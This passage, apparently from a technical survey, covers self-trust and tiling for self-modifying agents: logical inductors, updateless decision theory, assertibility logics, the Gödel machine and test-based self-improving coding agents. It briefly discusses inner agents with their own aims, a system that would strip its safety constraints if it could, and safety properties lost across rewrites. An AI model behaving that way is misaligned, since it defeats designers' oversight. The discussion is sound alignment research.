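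The argument has four conditions, including Eisenstat's assumption that "whatever I do" is worth as much as the specific action. The environment must also be fair, so that it is not bad news for the agent to learn that it is the one taking an action.

Third, the maximizer must be able to compute what any rival program would do next. Suppose the environment rewards a dance whose steps the agent half remembers. A program that knows the dance would do better than the agent could by guessing, so the agent has a reason to hand over control. But if the agent can compute the program's next move, it can make that move itself and remain a maximizer.

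The last condition is about trust in future beliefs. For a sentence φ about the agent's action on day n, it requires

Eₙ₋₁(U | φ) = Eₙ₋₁(Eₙ(U) | φ).

In words, if the agent supposes that φ is true, its estimate of U today must equal the estimate it expects to have tomorrow.

This is false for many sentences. Let φ be "the coin landed heads", and let U be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent supposes φ, it estimates U as 1. But if it won't have seen the coin by tomorrow, it will still estimate U as ½ then. The equation holds only if the agent will know by then whether φ is true. Diffractor thought this plausible for sentences about the agent's own action that day. A commenter objected that a logical inductor never becomes certain of some true sentences, because its theory cannot decide them. Diffractor replied that the condition was needed only for sentences the agent settles in time,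 but later became less confident about it.

If all the conditions hold exactly every day, each maximizer will choose another maximizer as its successor, forever. But for a logical inductor, the relevant equalities hold only in the limit.

The proof also requires the agent to take the best-looking action every time, which rules out *exploration*, or occasionally taking an action that does not look best. But without exploration, the agent's estimates for the actions it avoids can become nonsense. A logical inductor's guarantees about its estimates for an action apply only if the probabilities of taking that action on successive days add up to infinity, as the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … does.

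### Why updateless decision theory needs a better prior

A UDT agent's prior may be almost arbitrary if it is the first state of a logical inductor, because the inductor has not yet had time to make its beliefs coherent. If the inductor's first prices gave a false arithmetic statement a 90 per cent probability, an agent that always deferred to those prices would keep betting on the statement even after disproving it.

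Demski and colleagues want the agent to use its later calculations whenever that is to its advantage, as UDT already does with some ordinary evidence. For an action a, one can split its expected utility into branches, one for each observation o the agent might make:

E(u | a) = the sum, over all o, of p(o | a) × E(u | a, o).

Suppose the agent is deciding how to respond to one particular observation. If its choice has almost no effect on the probabilities of the branches or on the value of the other branches, only the branch with that observation matters. The agent can then act as though it had updated on the observation.

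It is unclear what counts as an observation when the agent is only thinking. An hour of calculation may change thousands of its probabilities without producing a single new fact that explains all the changes. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's whole list of probabilities as the observation. But a sentence stating the entire list is far longer than any sentence on it, so the inductor has no probability for that sentence. UDT therefore lacks the probabilities it needs to average over what the agent might come to believe.

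### Treating a change of mind as an observation

Demski and colleagues describe unpublished work in which Eisenstat proposed *Bayesian logical induction*, a way to supply the missing probabilities. A sentence is *small* on day n if the inductor has actually priced it, and *large* otherwise. A designer is free to set the prices of large sentences, because the program remains a logical inductor when they are changed.

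Let Qₙ be the inductor's actual price list on day n, let Q be one possible list, and let Q[φ] be the price that Q gives to φ. Eisenstat's main requirements for the new probabilities, Pₙ, are:

- If φ is small, Pₙ(φ) is its actual price, rounded so that only finitely many lists are possible.
- Pₙ₋₁(φ | Qₙ = Q) = Q[φ]. If the agent learned tomorrow's list today, it would adopt it.
- Pₙ₋₁(φ) = the sum, over all possible lists Q, of Pₙ₋₁(Qₙ = Q) × Q[φ]. Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities.

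Suppose the agent gives φ a probability of 0.3 and thinks two price lists are possible tomorrow, one with 0.9 for φ and the other with 0.1. It must give the first list a probability of ¼, since ¼ × 0.9 + ¾ × 0.1 = 0.3. If more thinking raises its probability for φ to 0.9, the change counts as an ordinary Bayesian update on the observation "this is now my price list". A policy can assign an action to each possible list, as UDT requires.

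These requirements also allow a useless solution, in which the agent is certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. It would then give probability zero to any change of mind. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the proposal incomplete.

They outline why the modified program is still a logical inductor and why its updates are Bayesian, but they do not prove a tiling theorem for it. They conjecture that two more constraints would allow a version of UDT 1.0 and a more realistic tiling theorem. The first requires the expectation of A + B to equal the expectation of A plus the expectation of B. The second, which Martín Soto proposed, requires an agent to believe each instance φ(c) at least as strongly as it believes "φ(x) for every x", even if the instance is a large sentence. An earlier attempt by Soto and Demski produced a version of UDT, but not a very good one,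 and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

### Learning which promises to believe

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, describes agents that learn directly which decisions lead to high rewards, without first assigning probabilities to sentences. Each day t, the agent chooses an option from a list, states an estimate eₜ of its reward, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what rewards the other options would have given.

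Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent must meet two requirements.

- *No overestimation.* In the limit, the average of eₜ − rₜ is at most 0.
- *Coverage.* Suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days. The agent must then have tested it by following its recommendations, and the total of reward minus promise over those tests must fall without limit.

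An agent can meet both requirements by holding an auction every day. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, such as 1/(t × i²) for hypothesis number i on day t. The total allowance paid each day shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so it can always bid again.

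Such an agent can cope with a kind of hostile environment. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, while option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A, and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew its own choice and the value of both options would always prefer the other option, so standard decision theory gives it no consistent answer. The bounded agent considers the hypothesis "choose A and promise 0.5". Choosing A always gives the promised reward, so the agent's estimate can be below 0.5 on only finitely many days. Since it cannot overestimate on average, it must earn an average of 0.5, which requires choosing A almost all the time.

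Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that, apart from some trivial cases, an agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it judges. If these include everything computable in time g(t), the agent cannot run within that limit. It could still learn to rely on a much more powerful successor if one of its options was to let the successor decide. A hypothesis that recommends this option and promises a reward of 0.8 takes almost no computation. But to test it, the agent would have to repeatedly hand over control and get it back. The theory also ignores how a choice affects rewards on later days.

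### An error that vanishes on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* uses agents of this kind to weaken the assumption in its title. The note is unsigned, but its author is probably Eduard Kapelko, because it appears on the website of a mathematics PhD student who goes by Ed and lists a paper on "cyclic ablation". In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) reported experiments on removing deceptive behaviour from a small language model.

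According to the note, the agent undervalues its unknown later action by an amount ε that shrinks with experience, so any apparent gain from rewriting itself shrinks too. Suppose the agent faces the same pair of decisions every day, and let w(a, b) be the average reward for taking a now and b later. Let v be the highest such average among pairs that do not modify the agent. Each day's shortfall is v − w(a, b) for the pair the agent chooses. The theorem is that the average shortfall approaches zero.

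1. For each pair, take the hypothesis "choose this pair and promise w(a, b) − δ", where δ is a small positive number. On average, the pair pays more than this hypothesis promises.
2. The hypothesis's record therefore cannot fall without limit, so the agent's estimate can be below w(a, b) − δ on only finitely many days.
3. This holds for the best pair and for every δ, so in the limit the agent's estimate is at least v.
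4. The agent does not overestimate on average, so its average reward is also at least v in the limit.
5. No pair pays more than v on average, so the average shortfall goes to zero.

This argument is sound if each pair's average reward stays the same on every relevant set of days. But its hypotheses recommend both actions together. In the button game, the agent would choose among the four pairs of presses and learn to press green twice, whereas UDT 1.0 makes each choice separately and can get stuck pressing red.

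For separate choices, the note needs one of three further conditions.

- *Independent branches.* The probability of each later action must not depend on the current action, and vice versa. One current action must also be strictly best whatever the later action is. The button game violates this, since green is best with green and red is best with red.
- *Domination.* The agent's current action must be at least as good as any alternative, whatever the later action is. The agent can check this using its own estimates, and the branches need not be independent. The button game still fails, because green is worse than red if the later press is red. The guarantee also covers only arrangements that meet the condition, and the best one may not.
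- *Forced exploration.* The agent must commit to trying every pair infinitely often, but on a shrinking proportion of days. It could explore on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which makes 100 of the first 10,000 days. This condition allows the button game, but the agent must be able to repeat the decision indefinitely.

The proofs for independent branches and domination have a gap. They use the lemma that the agent's doubts about its decision procedure fade, even assuming it takes a particular action. The lemma requires that action to have positive probability in the limit, but the proofs also apply it to actions the agent has learned to avoid, whose probability goes to zero. The proofs also rely on the extra coherence constraints from Demski and colleagues, who only conjectured that these would be enough.

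With forced exploration, the agent measures each pair's value by trying it, so the central comparison avoids this gap. The note's claim to have removed omniscience is therefore most convincing for an agent that can practise the same decision forever. The note also does not settle what happens if the successor runs its own inductor, since the parent would then be comparing two separate sets of prices.

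### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, in which the agent learns to predict its own actions as well as what it will perceive. The agent has beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which includes both the agent and its surroundings. If the true universe is among those it considers, a condition known as the *grain of truth*, its predictions converge to the true probabilities.

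Such an agent can use its own choice as evidence. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy, cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate too, so the agent cooperates. The tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that the agent has suitable beliefs about its other responses. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe learn such beliefs from experience.

The grain of truth is hard to secure because the true universe contains the agent itself and perhaps others equally complex. A bounded inductive agent faces a similar difficulty because it needs more computing time than any of its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device, so their agents are ideals that a computer could not run.

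Their main results describe what such agents converge to in games with one another, and do not include a tiling theorem. The convergence of the agent's predictions also applies only to the history that actually unfolds, so an agent might predict its ordinary behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about a rewrite it never makes.

### Modifications that cannot be undone

A guarantee about averages permits mistakes as long as they become rare. Suppose an agent makes a bad choice on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By day one million it has made 20 bad choices, or one on 0.002 per cent of days. It never stops making bad choices, but its average shortfall still goes to zero.

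Bad choices do little harm if each affects only one day's reward. But if one is a permanent rewrite of the agent's program, every later day may be worse, and the new program may be unable to learn from the mistake. The theorem about average shortfall does not count this loss, because it assumes each day is a new attempt at the same decision.

The agent also cannot simply wait until it has learned enough, because none of these theorems gives a time by which its estimates will be reliable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists this as a gap in the theory of logical inductors.

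Forced exploration does not test a permanent rewrite either. In *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the exploring agent imitates the rewrite instead of making an irreversible change, takes the action that the rewrite would have forced, and measures the result. It then infers the value of the real rewrite by assuming that the environment is fair. For example, a robot could pretend to solder a circuit and then act as the new circuit would have made it act. If this works well, the robot has learned that the action is good, but not whether real soldering would damage the circuit next to it.

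The note also keeps the restriction that each rewrite forces only one later action. An agent imitating a rewrite that permanently changes its behaviour would have to keep up the imitation forever. A rewrite that a timer reverses after a day would fit the theory better, because the agent could try it many times, as long as the timer survived the rewrite.

*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* argues that agents should learn about the world before they make irreversible commitments. A UDT agent honours bargains that looked good under its prior, even when its designers already know that the worlds that would benefit are not the real one. The post also warns that an agent that can edit its own code before it understands what it is doing "will usually just give itself brain damage".

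The post suggests that designers withhold the ability to self-modify until the agent is roughly as intelligent as they are. Alternatively, they could give it a prior that makes it wary of changing itself, or design it to trust only them to edit its code. An agent that merely lacks the ability to rewrite itself may still want to, in which case it does not tile. The post accepts this, on the grounds that an agent that is part of the world can never be fully sure of controlling what its future selves do.

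## Is the obstacle a product of how the agent is modelled?

The tiling theorems of Demski and colleagues avoid the Löbian obstacle by replacing proof with expected utility as the agent's rule for acting. Other researchers keep a role for logic but argue that the 2013 model misdescribes the agent. The model may require the agent to prove something it only needs to assume, or it may give the agent too much knowledge of itself.

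In the 2013 model, the parent has to infer "b achieves the goal" from "the successor has proved that b achieves the goal". Any new description of the agent still has to include a justification for that inference.

### Relying on a logic without proving it sound

An agent that uses a formal theory to reason about the world needs an *interpretation*, which links the theory's symbols to numbers, objects or events. It also has to assume that the theorems are true under that interpretation. This assumption is a *metalogical belief*, a belief about the theory rather than a theorem of it.

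Some critics think the obstacle disappears if an agent can hold metalogical beliefs, such as the belief that its theory is reliable. They argue that an agent needs this belief to act sensibly on its own proofs, and that an agent with this belief should accept a proof from any source, including a successor with far more computing power. On this view, Löb's theorem shows only that the theory cannot prove its own reliability, and people use logic every day without such a proof.

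Supporters of the original model accept that an agent could have such a belief, but ask what the agent would do differently. If the belief doesn't affect its decisions, the agent proves the same sentences and rejects the same successors as before.

Suppose instead that the agent may act on the belief. If its theory is T₀, it is in effect using T₁, which is T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀. It can approve a successor that uses only T₀, but not one that shares its belief and so also uses T₁. The proposal is then the first step in the chain of weakening theories.

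Letting both agents use T₁ in the background while accepting only proofs in T₀ is one defence, but it fails when the parent decides whether to build the successor. The parent's argument for building it relies on the soundness schema of T₀, so the argument is not a proof in T₀ and the parent cannot accept it. If only the parent is allowed to accept such arguments, the successor is the weaker agent and cannot approve a successor of its own.

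Each sentence □φ → φ is an ordinary sentence of the theory and mentions no interpretation, so Löb's theorem applies to it. This counts against another defence, that a theory cannot state its own soundness because an interpretation cannot be one of the things it interprets. Tarski showed that a theory cannot define its own interpretation as a whole, but a stronger theory can define it, which again leads from T₀ to something like T₁.

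An agent can act on principles that it does not endorse. The agent in the 2013 model acts on proofs in its theory without endorsing the theory in general, so it already relies on its logic in the way the critics recommend. This is enough when it has a proof, because it can check the proof line by line. But to approve a successor, it would have to endorse proofs that nobody has found yet.

The critics also object to the definition of trust, since an agent that doesn't trust itself would waste time second-guessing its own actions. Redefining trust so that an agent counts as trusting another whenever it accepts the other's proofs would not solve the original problem of delegation, because the parent would still refuse to put the successor in charge of anything.

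A more radical version of the proposal treats logic as a tool for a learning system. The system could decide when to consult a theorem prover and how far to rely on it, and could revise the logic when its predictions failed. Such an agent need not prove anything before acting, so it doesn't face the obstacle in its original form. However, the need for self-trust moves from the logic to the learning system, which has to decide whether to trust a successor, and the proposal doesn't explain what would make that decision a good one. The system can learn from observation that a logic has failed, but it can't use observation to check a claim about infinitely many numbers, or about what a successor will do in situations that have not arisen.

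### An agent that does not always know what it knows

Philosophers and game theorists often model agents with *epistemic logic*, which adds symbols for knowledge and belief to ordinary logic. Kφ means that the agent knows φ, and Bφ that it believes φ. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that the most popular of these logics break down if the agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge or beliefs, such as "I do not believe this sentence".

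Löb's theorem follows for knowledge whenever four conditions hold:

- *Self-reference.* For any φ, there is a sentence L equivalent to "if the agent knows L, then φ".
- *Distribution.* K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ).
- *Necessitation.* If the logic proves φ, it also proves Kφ.
- *Positive introspection.* Kφ → KKφ. If the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ.

The last three are the properties that Löb identified for provability, with K in place of □. The standard logic of knowledge satisfies them, and it also has the *truth axiom*, Kφ → φ, since nobody can know something false. By necessitation, the agent knows Kφ → φ for every φ, so Löb's theorem implies that it knows every φ.

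The standard logic of belief has no truth axiom, because beliefs can be false, but it does require that the agent never believes a contradiction. Even this requirement conflicts with Löb's theorem. The logic proves ¬B⊥, which is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥. By necessitation the agent believes B⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it then believes ⊥.

Ahrenbach removes positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. In the nine-line proof of Löb's theorem, positive introspection corresponds to property (c), which gives line 4, □L → □□L. By line 3, φ is provable if L and "L is provable" are both provable. Without line 4, nothing guarantees the second condition, so line 5 does not follow. Ahrenbach's version of the proof takes place entirely within the agent's knowledge and uses positive introspection twice, once at this step and again near the end to get from KL to KKL.

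The repaired logic keeps distribution, the truth axiom, necessitation and the ban on believing contradictions, and an agent in it believes whatever it knows. It has no *negative introspection*, by which an agent that does not know something knows that it does not, because in the standard logics that axiom leads back to positive introspection. In place of the lost axioms, Ahrenbach offers two weaker ones:

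- *Reasonable belief.* If the agent believes φ, it does not believe that it fails to know φ.
- *Supported belief.* If the agent believes φ, it does not know that it fails to know φ.

Each gives a separate logic, and the second is weaker. A stronger axiom, on which an agent that believes φ also believes that it knows φ, would be too strong because it would restore positive introspection. Since knowledge implies belief, the agent would then also believe that it believes φ.

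Ahrenbach proves that Löb's theorem no longer follows. But the knowledge half of the logic still leads to a contradiction if the agent can consider self-referential sentences, as Ahrenbach insists it must. The contradiction comes from a sentence δ that is equivalent to "the agent does not know δ".

1. Kδ → δ, by the truth axiom.
2. δ → ¬Kδ, by the definition of δ.
3. So Kδ → ¬Kδ, and therefore ¬Kδ.
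4. So δ, by the definition of δ.
5. Kδ, by necessitation, which contradicts line 3.

None of these lines uses introspection. Ahrenbach's proof of safety relies on small models that do not contain a sentence like δ. The belief half avoids this contradiction because it has no truth axiom. The consistency of RKf, the system for self-referential probabilities, supports this, because its rules for certainty match Ahrenbach's basic rules for belief.

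Ahrenbach does not discuss building successors, but the logic can be applied to them. If the successor acts on its *beliefs*, the parent learns only that the successor believes b will achieve the goal. The logic does not let the parent conclude from this that b will achieve it.

If the successor acts only on what it *knows*, the truth axiom immediately gives the parent the missing step, for any successor and any number of generations. But the same axiom produces the contradiction. Such a successor is also hard to build, because a program needs a test it can run before it acts, and Ahrenbach's agents cannot always tell which of their beliefs count as knowledge.

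An agent that acts on proofs can check them mechanically, so it has a test it can run. For the same reason, it cannot give up positive introspection. A theory of the usual strength can prove that its own proofs are proofs, so property (c) is a theorem about it rather than an optional axiom. The repaired logics therefore suit agents whose beliefs are not proofs. Löb's theorem may well fail for those agents, but the parent still needs a reason to think that the successor's beliefs are true.

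### Truth and assertibility

Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* replaces truth with the weaker notion of assertibility. A sentence φ is *assertible* (written Aφ) if it has a perfect rational justification. Weaver accepts the principle φ → Aφ, called *capture*, on the grounds that anyone with a proof of φ can recognize it as a proof. He rejects the converse, Aφ → φ, called *release*. Accepting release would be circular because it would mean endorsing every proof at once, including proofs that use release.

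Without release, the liar paradox does no harm. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible".

1. Suppose L is true. Then L is not assertible, by its definition, but it is assertible by capture. So L is false.
2. By capture, "L is false" is assertible.
3. To reach a contradiction, one would have to show that L is not assertible. With release this is easy, because a false sentence could not be assertible. Without release the argument stops.

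Weaver also has to give up the rule that every sentence mentioning assertibility is either true or false. With that rule, the liar sentence would make a contradiction assertible.

A theory can now endorse itself in a limited way. Weaver starts with a theory containing Peano arithmetic, adds axioms for A, and then adds an axiom stating that all the others are assertible. That last axiom is assertible by capture. If φ and φ → ψ are assertible, so is ψ. Applying this reasoning line by line to its own proofs, the extended theory proves, as a single sentence, that everything it proves is assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible, though it cannot prove that it is consistent.

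To make use of this, Weaver changes the rule for acting so that if a proof of φ permits an action, a proof of Aφ does too. Suppose a machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs, and the assistant reports that it has proved φ. The machine then knows that φ is provable, infers that φ is assertible, and may act without checking the proof. An agent could use a notebook of old theorems in the same way.

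Letting the machine act on "φ is provable" as well as on φ would be simpler, but would not cover every case. Suppose the machine may act once it has proved that no stage of some process will ever fail. It might prove "for every n, I can prove that stage n will not fail" but be unable to prove that no stage will ever fail. No consistent theory of this kind can always infer the second statement from the first, because it could then prove its own consistency. With assertibility the machine can make this inference, because if every instance is assertible, so is the general statement.

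A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve than an assistant that only reports theorems, because the parent has to vouch for the successor's judgements in advance. Suppose each agent may perform an action only after proving that the action makes AG true, where AG means "it is assertible that the goal G is achieved". D(b) means "the successor performs b".

1. If the successor performs b, it has a proof of D(b) → AG.
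2. Since everything provable is assertible, D(b) → AG is assertible.
3. D(b) is true, so by capture it is assertible.
4. From lines 2 and 3, AG is assertible, which gives AAG.

The parent needed AG but has AAG. Removing the extra A would require an instance of release, which here corresponds to the soundness schema.

The parent could approve the successor if its own rule asked only for AAG. More generally, each agent's rule can have one more A than its successor's. As with the chain of weakening theories, a finite supply of A's eventually runs out. To let the line of agents continue forever, Weaver gives them unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with axioms stating that each number is one more than the next. Any finite collection of these axioms is true of some ordinary numbers, so the whole set is consistent. But no ordinary numbers satisfy all of them, because a countdown from an ordinary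 number has to end.

All the agents now use the same theory, and their rules are the same for practical purposes. The construction resembles Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's countdown, and Weaver admitted that it was also nonstandard. He thought their version of the problem was unlikely to have any standard solution.

The construction also doesn't guarantee that any agent achieves the goal. The parent's argument requires the successor to take some permitted action, but that action can be building another successor, so the agents could procrastinate forever.

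Weaver's approach lets the parent use proofs it has not checked when the successor only thinks. The parent can't conclude φ from Aφ ("φ is assertible"), but it acts on Aφ because its designer gave it a rule to do so. The designer's reason for that rule comes from outside the parent's theory. Weaver proves that if the axioms of the original theory are true, the extended theory will never prove a false sentence of arithmetic assertible. Consistent axioms are not enough. If the original theory is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the extended theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The designer therefore still has to trust that the original axioms are true.

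### People predict themselves without proofs

People make plans that depend on what they will do next year without first solving a problem in logic. One critic, who had worked on both AI and program verification, argued that MIRI had posed the problem too abstractly. Human reasoning did not seem close to being limited by Löb's theorem, and the critic saw no reason why an AI's reasoning should be different. The critic concluded that MIRI should have started from concrete examples in which the obstacle caused trouble.

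The critic also pointed to *program analysis*, the use of programs to prove facts about other programs. No method can settle every question about every program, but this is rarely a problem for engineers. An analysis tool may show that a program meets its specification, find a counterexample or reach no answer. An AI choosing how to rewrite itself could avoid rewrites for which its tools reached no answer. For example, it could group the possible states of the world into a finite number of classes and record every move from one class to another that a new decision procedure might cause. A computer can answer any question about such a finite system.

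The defenders answered that the obstacle has a different source. When analysis tools fail on some programs, an AI can choose others. But the agent in the 2013 model fails to approve successors that reason as well as it does or better, which are the ones its designers most want it to approve.

They also noticed that the critic was using the forbidden inference. The critic had suggested requiring a proof of safety with every rewrite, and assumed that the resulting AI would be safe because it makes only changes it has proved safe, and whatever it has proved safe is safe. A designer can reason this way about the AI, but Löb's theorem prevents the AI from reasoning this way about a successor that follows the same rule.

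Whether the AI would need such an argument depends on the rewrite. Suppose it wants to replace a slow sorting routine with a fast one. It can prove that both routines always produce the same list, so a rule that allows changes with no effect on behaviour would permit this one without appeal to soundness. Program analysis is good at questions of this kind, such as showing that a loop must end because a counter decreases on each pass.

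It is much harder to see how such methods would cover the millionth program in a line, built by a far more intelligent predecessor on principles the first program did not understand. Since the first program cannot inspect that design, it would have to argue that each program in the line builds only safe successors, which means trusting reasoning it has not seen.

The defenders did not deny that people manage to trust their own reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had remarked that any way round the difficulty available to people should also be available to an AI. But someone would first have to work out what it was, and no formal account yet captured an agent that thinks "my decisions are good because my beliefs match the world". The defenders saw the obstacle as a precise example of this gap in the theory, and they did not expect an AI to cause a disaster by failing to overcome it.

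They also doubted that the human method would be reliable enough. People often mispredict what they will do in a different mood, and they have never had to judge changes to their own minds. One defender imagined a computer emulation of a person who tries to become far more intelligent through billions of small changes to himself. The defender expected him either to end up with very different values, since small errors accumulate, or to stop when he realized that he could not be confident enough.

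The two sides eventually agreed on where they differed. The critic thought that human reasoning, even if not safe enough for this purpose, made it likely that some similar kind of reasoning was safe enough and that Löb's theorem would not apply to it. The defender thought this possible but not very likely, and wanted to search closer to formal logic. Neither could settle the matter with an example. The defender could describe simple logical agents that faced the obstacle, but not a realistic AI, because nobody then knew how to write a general AI.

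The human case shows that self-trust need not take the form of a proof. But people who rely on their future judgement are still trusting themselves, and nobody can yet say exactly when they are right to. Program analysis removes the need for self-trust only when the parent can check its successor's behaviour in advance.

### Keeping the top level fixed

An AI system could improve a great deal without changing the part that does the improving. In deep learning, for instance, a training procedure written by people can stay the same while the network it trains becomes far more capable. One proposal is to accept a fixed top level like this, which would never have to approve a replacement for itself, and give up on systems that rewrite themselves completely. Weaver similarly suggests limiting which code a machine may rewrite.

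In the 2013 model, this change would stop the theories from getting weaker. Suppose the top level reasons in T₁ and every lower-level program acts only on proofs in T₀. The top level has the soundness schema of T₀, so it can approve a lower-level program and later replace it with a better one, any number of times. Because the top level approves each program directly, the hundredth has the same theory as the first. Later programs may be much better at finding proofs, but none can use a stronger theory than T₀, and the top level never improves.

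If the top level really is fixed, the system does not need to trust itself. Its designers must instead be confident in the top level without the system's help. They must also keep the lower-level programs from building agents elsewhere, since a program could write a successor for another computer without touching its own code.

Demski, who has turned from proofs to tiling results for probabilistic agents, raised a different problem. He argued that designers who use training to produce an algorithm they do not understand cannot rule out that it contains *inner agents*, parts that pursue their own aims and may have their own views about self-improvement. A fixed training procedure does not prevent this. Demski also doubted that a theorem about what the system converges to would help, because a system that learns anything interesting would take too long to converge.

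The researcher who proposed the fixed top level replied that a good enough guarantee would also have to cover these inner parts and show that they were too limited to improve themselves. The researcher thought that people were nowhere near competent enough to design training with such a guarantee, and might not be within two decades.

Demski holds that tiling matters even if the designers never intend to let a system change itself. If the system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, the designers are in effect working against it and have to make sure it never gets the chance.

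## What do self-modifying AI systems rely on in place of self-trust proofs?

Some AI programs now rewrite their own code. The best-known ones test each new version on a set of tasks and look at its score, rather than proving that it is reliable. Many of them are named after an earlier design that did require a proof.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program interacts with the outside world while another searches for proofs. The program's axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that takes into account the computation used. The program switches to new code when it finds a proof that switching now has higher expected utility than leaving the current code alone.

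Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that switching now is better than keeping the current code and continuing to search for improvements. Schmidhuber concluded that every switch is globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent. Consistency is not enough, because consistent axioms can still be false, and a proof from false axioms could lead to a harmful rewrite. Whether the axioms are assumed to be consistent or true, the designers have to make that assumption, because the machine cannot prove its own axioms consistent.

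The Löbian obstacle appears when the replacement would also rewrite itself based on proofs. To show that the switch is worthwhile, the machine has to estimate what the later rewrites will do, but the only information available in advance is that each will come with a proof of its benefit. Inferring that a rewrite is beneficial because it is provably beneficial requires the soundness schema. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine might easily prove the value of doubling the speed of a routine in its proof searcher. But a faster search is useful only if the rewrites it finds are good, so even this proof needs an independent reason to expect good rewrites.

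The machine can still approve simple replacements. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the highest reward comes from pressing a lever repeatedly, and a short proof shows that the machine should drop a slow set-up routine and start pressing. The machine can work out exactly what the lever-pressing program will do.

A Gödel machine can adopt an improvement only if it can prove the benefit with the time and memory it has. For systems built around language models, this requirement rules out almost every improvement. A tool for running tests may help one coding agent and hinder another, depending on how developers trained the underlying model, and nobody knows how to state the relevant facts as axioms.

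### Testing instead of proving

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with an experiment. The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats the following steps.

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High-scoring agents with few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
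2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. The system discards it if it can no longer edit code.
4. Agents that pass attempt more tasks, up to 200 for the most promising ones.
5. Every working agent joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The agents rewrite only the code around the language model, which stays fixed. They cannot change the rules for scoring agents or picking parents.

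After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks the researchers used from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in Python software. The first agent had solved 20 per cent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements were ordinary engineering. One let the agent replace a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, and another had it attempt a task several times and ask a model to choose the best solution.

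Not every rewrite helped. Some agents lost the ability to edit code, and two of the rewrites that led to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score. The system could recover from these mistakes by returning to an older agent in the archive. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, one poor rewrite made later improvements harder.

The system avoids the Löbian obstacle because none of its steps requires a proof of soundness. It runs the successor and counts the tasks solved instead of relying on the successor's proofs. It can do this without predicting the successor's actions, which satisfies the Vingean principle. But a score on 200 tasks is only evidence about the next task, and the system has no argument that such evidence will remain reliable for the successor's successors.

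### More recent systems

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants perform rather than by their own scores. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has already tested. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine's score as 56.7 per cent on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks.

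*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rewriting agent more evidence to work from. The agent can compare its own attempts at several tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another line. Starting from the same agent and using the same number of tests, the Mendel system raised the score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised it to 73.3. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the Mendel system raised the score from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised it to 77.9. Liu and colleagues add that better evidence does not guarantee a correct rewrite.

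In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people turns test results into instructions for the next rewrite. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let the agents edit that procedure too. Their agents improved at predicting which research papers a conference would accept, from 0 to 71 per cent, and at designing rewards for training a simulated robot, from a score of 0.060 to 0.372. Part of the first gain came from learning to answer in the required format, which the starting agent never did. The tests stayed fixed, and so did the method for choosing which agents to modify in the main experiments.

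*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent that does machine-learning research. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the agent's average score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. However, the human-built agent, running on a stronger language model, wrote the rewrites. When the researchers had one of the improved agents write them instead, it also found improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at this than the human-built agent.

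### How small risks add up

Yudkowsky argued for proof because small risks accumulate when a system rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite independently has a chance δ of destroying some wanted property, such as asking permission before deleting files, and nothing restores it, the property survives n rewrites with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. Even if δ is 0.001, a tenth of the risk in his example, the property has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

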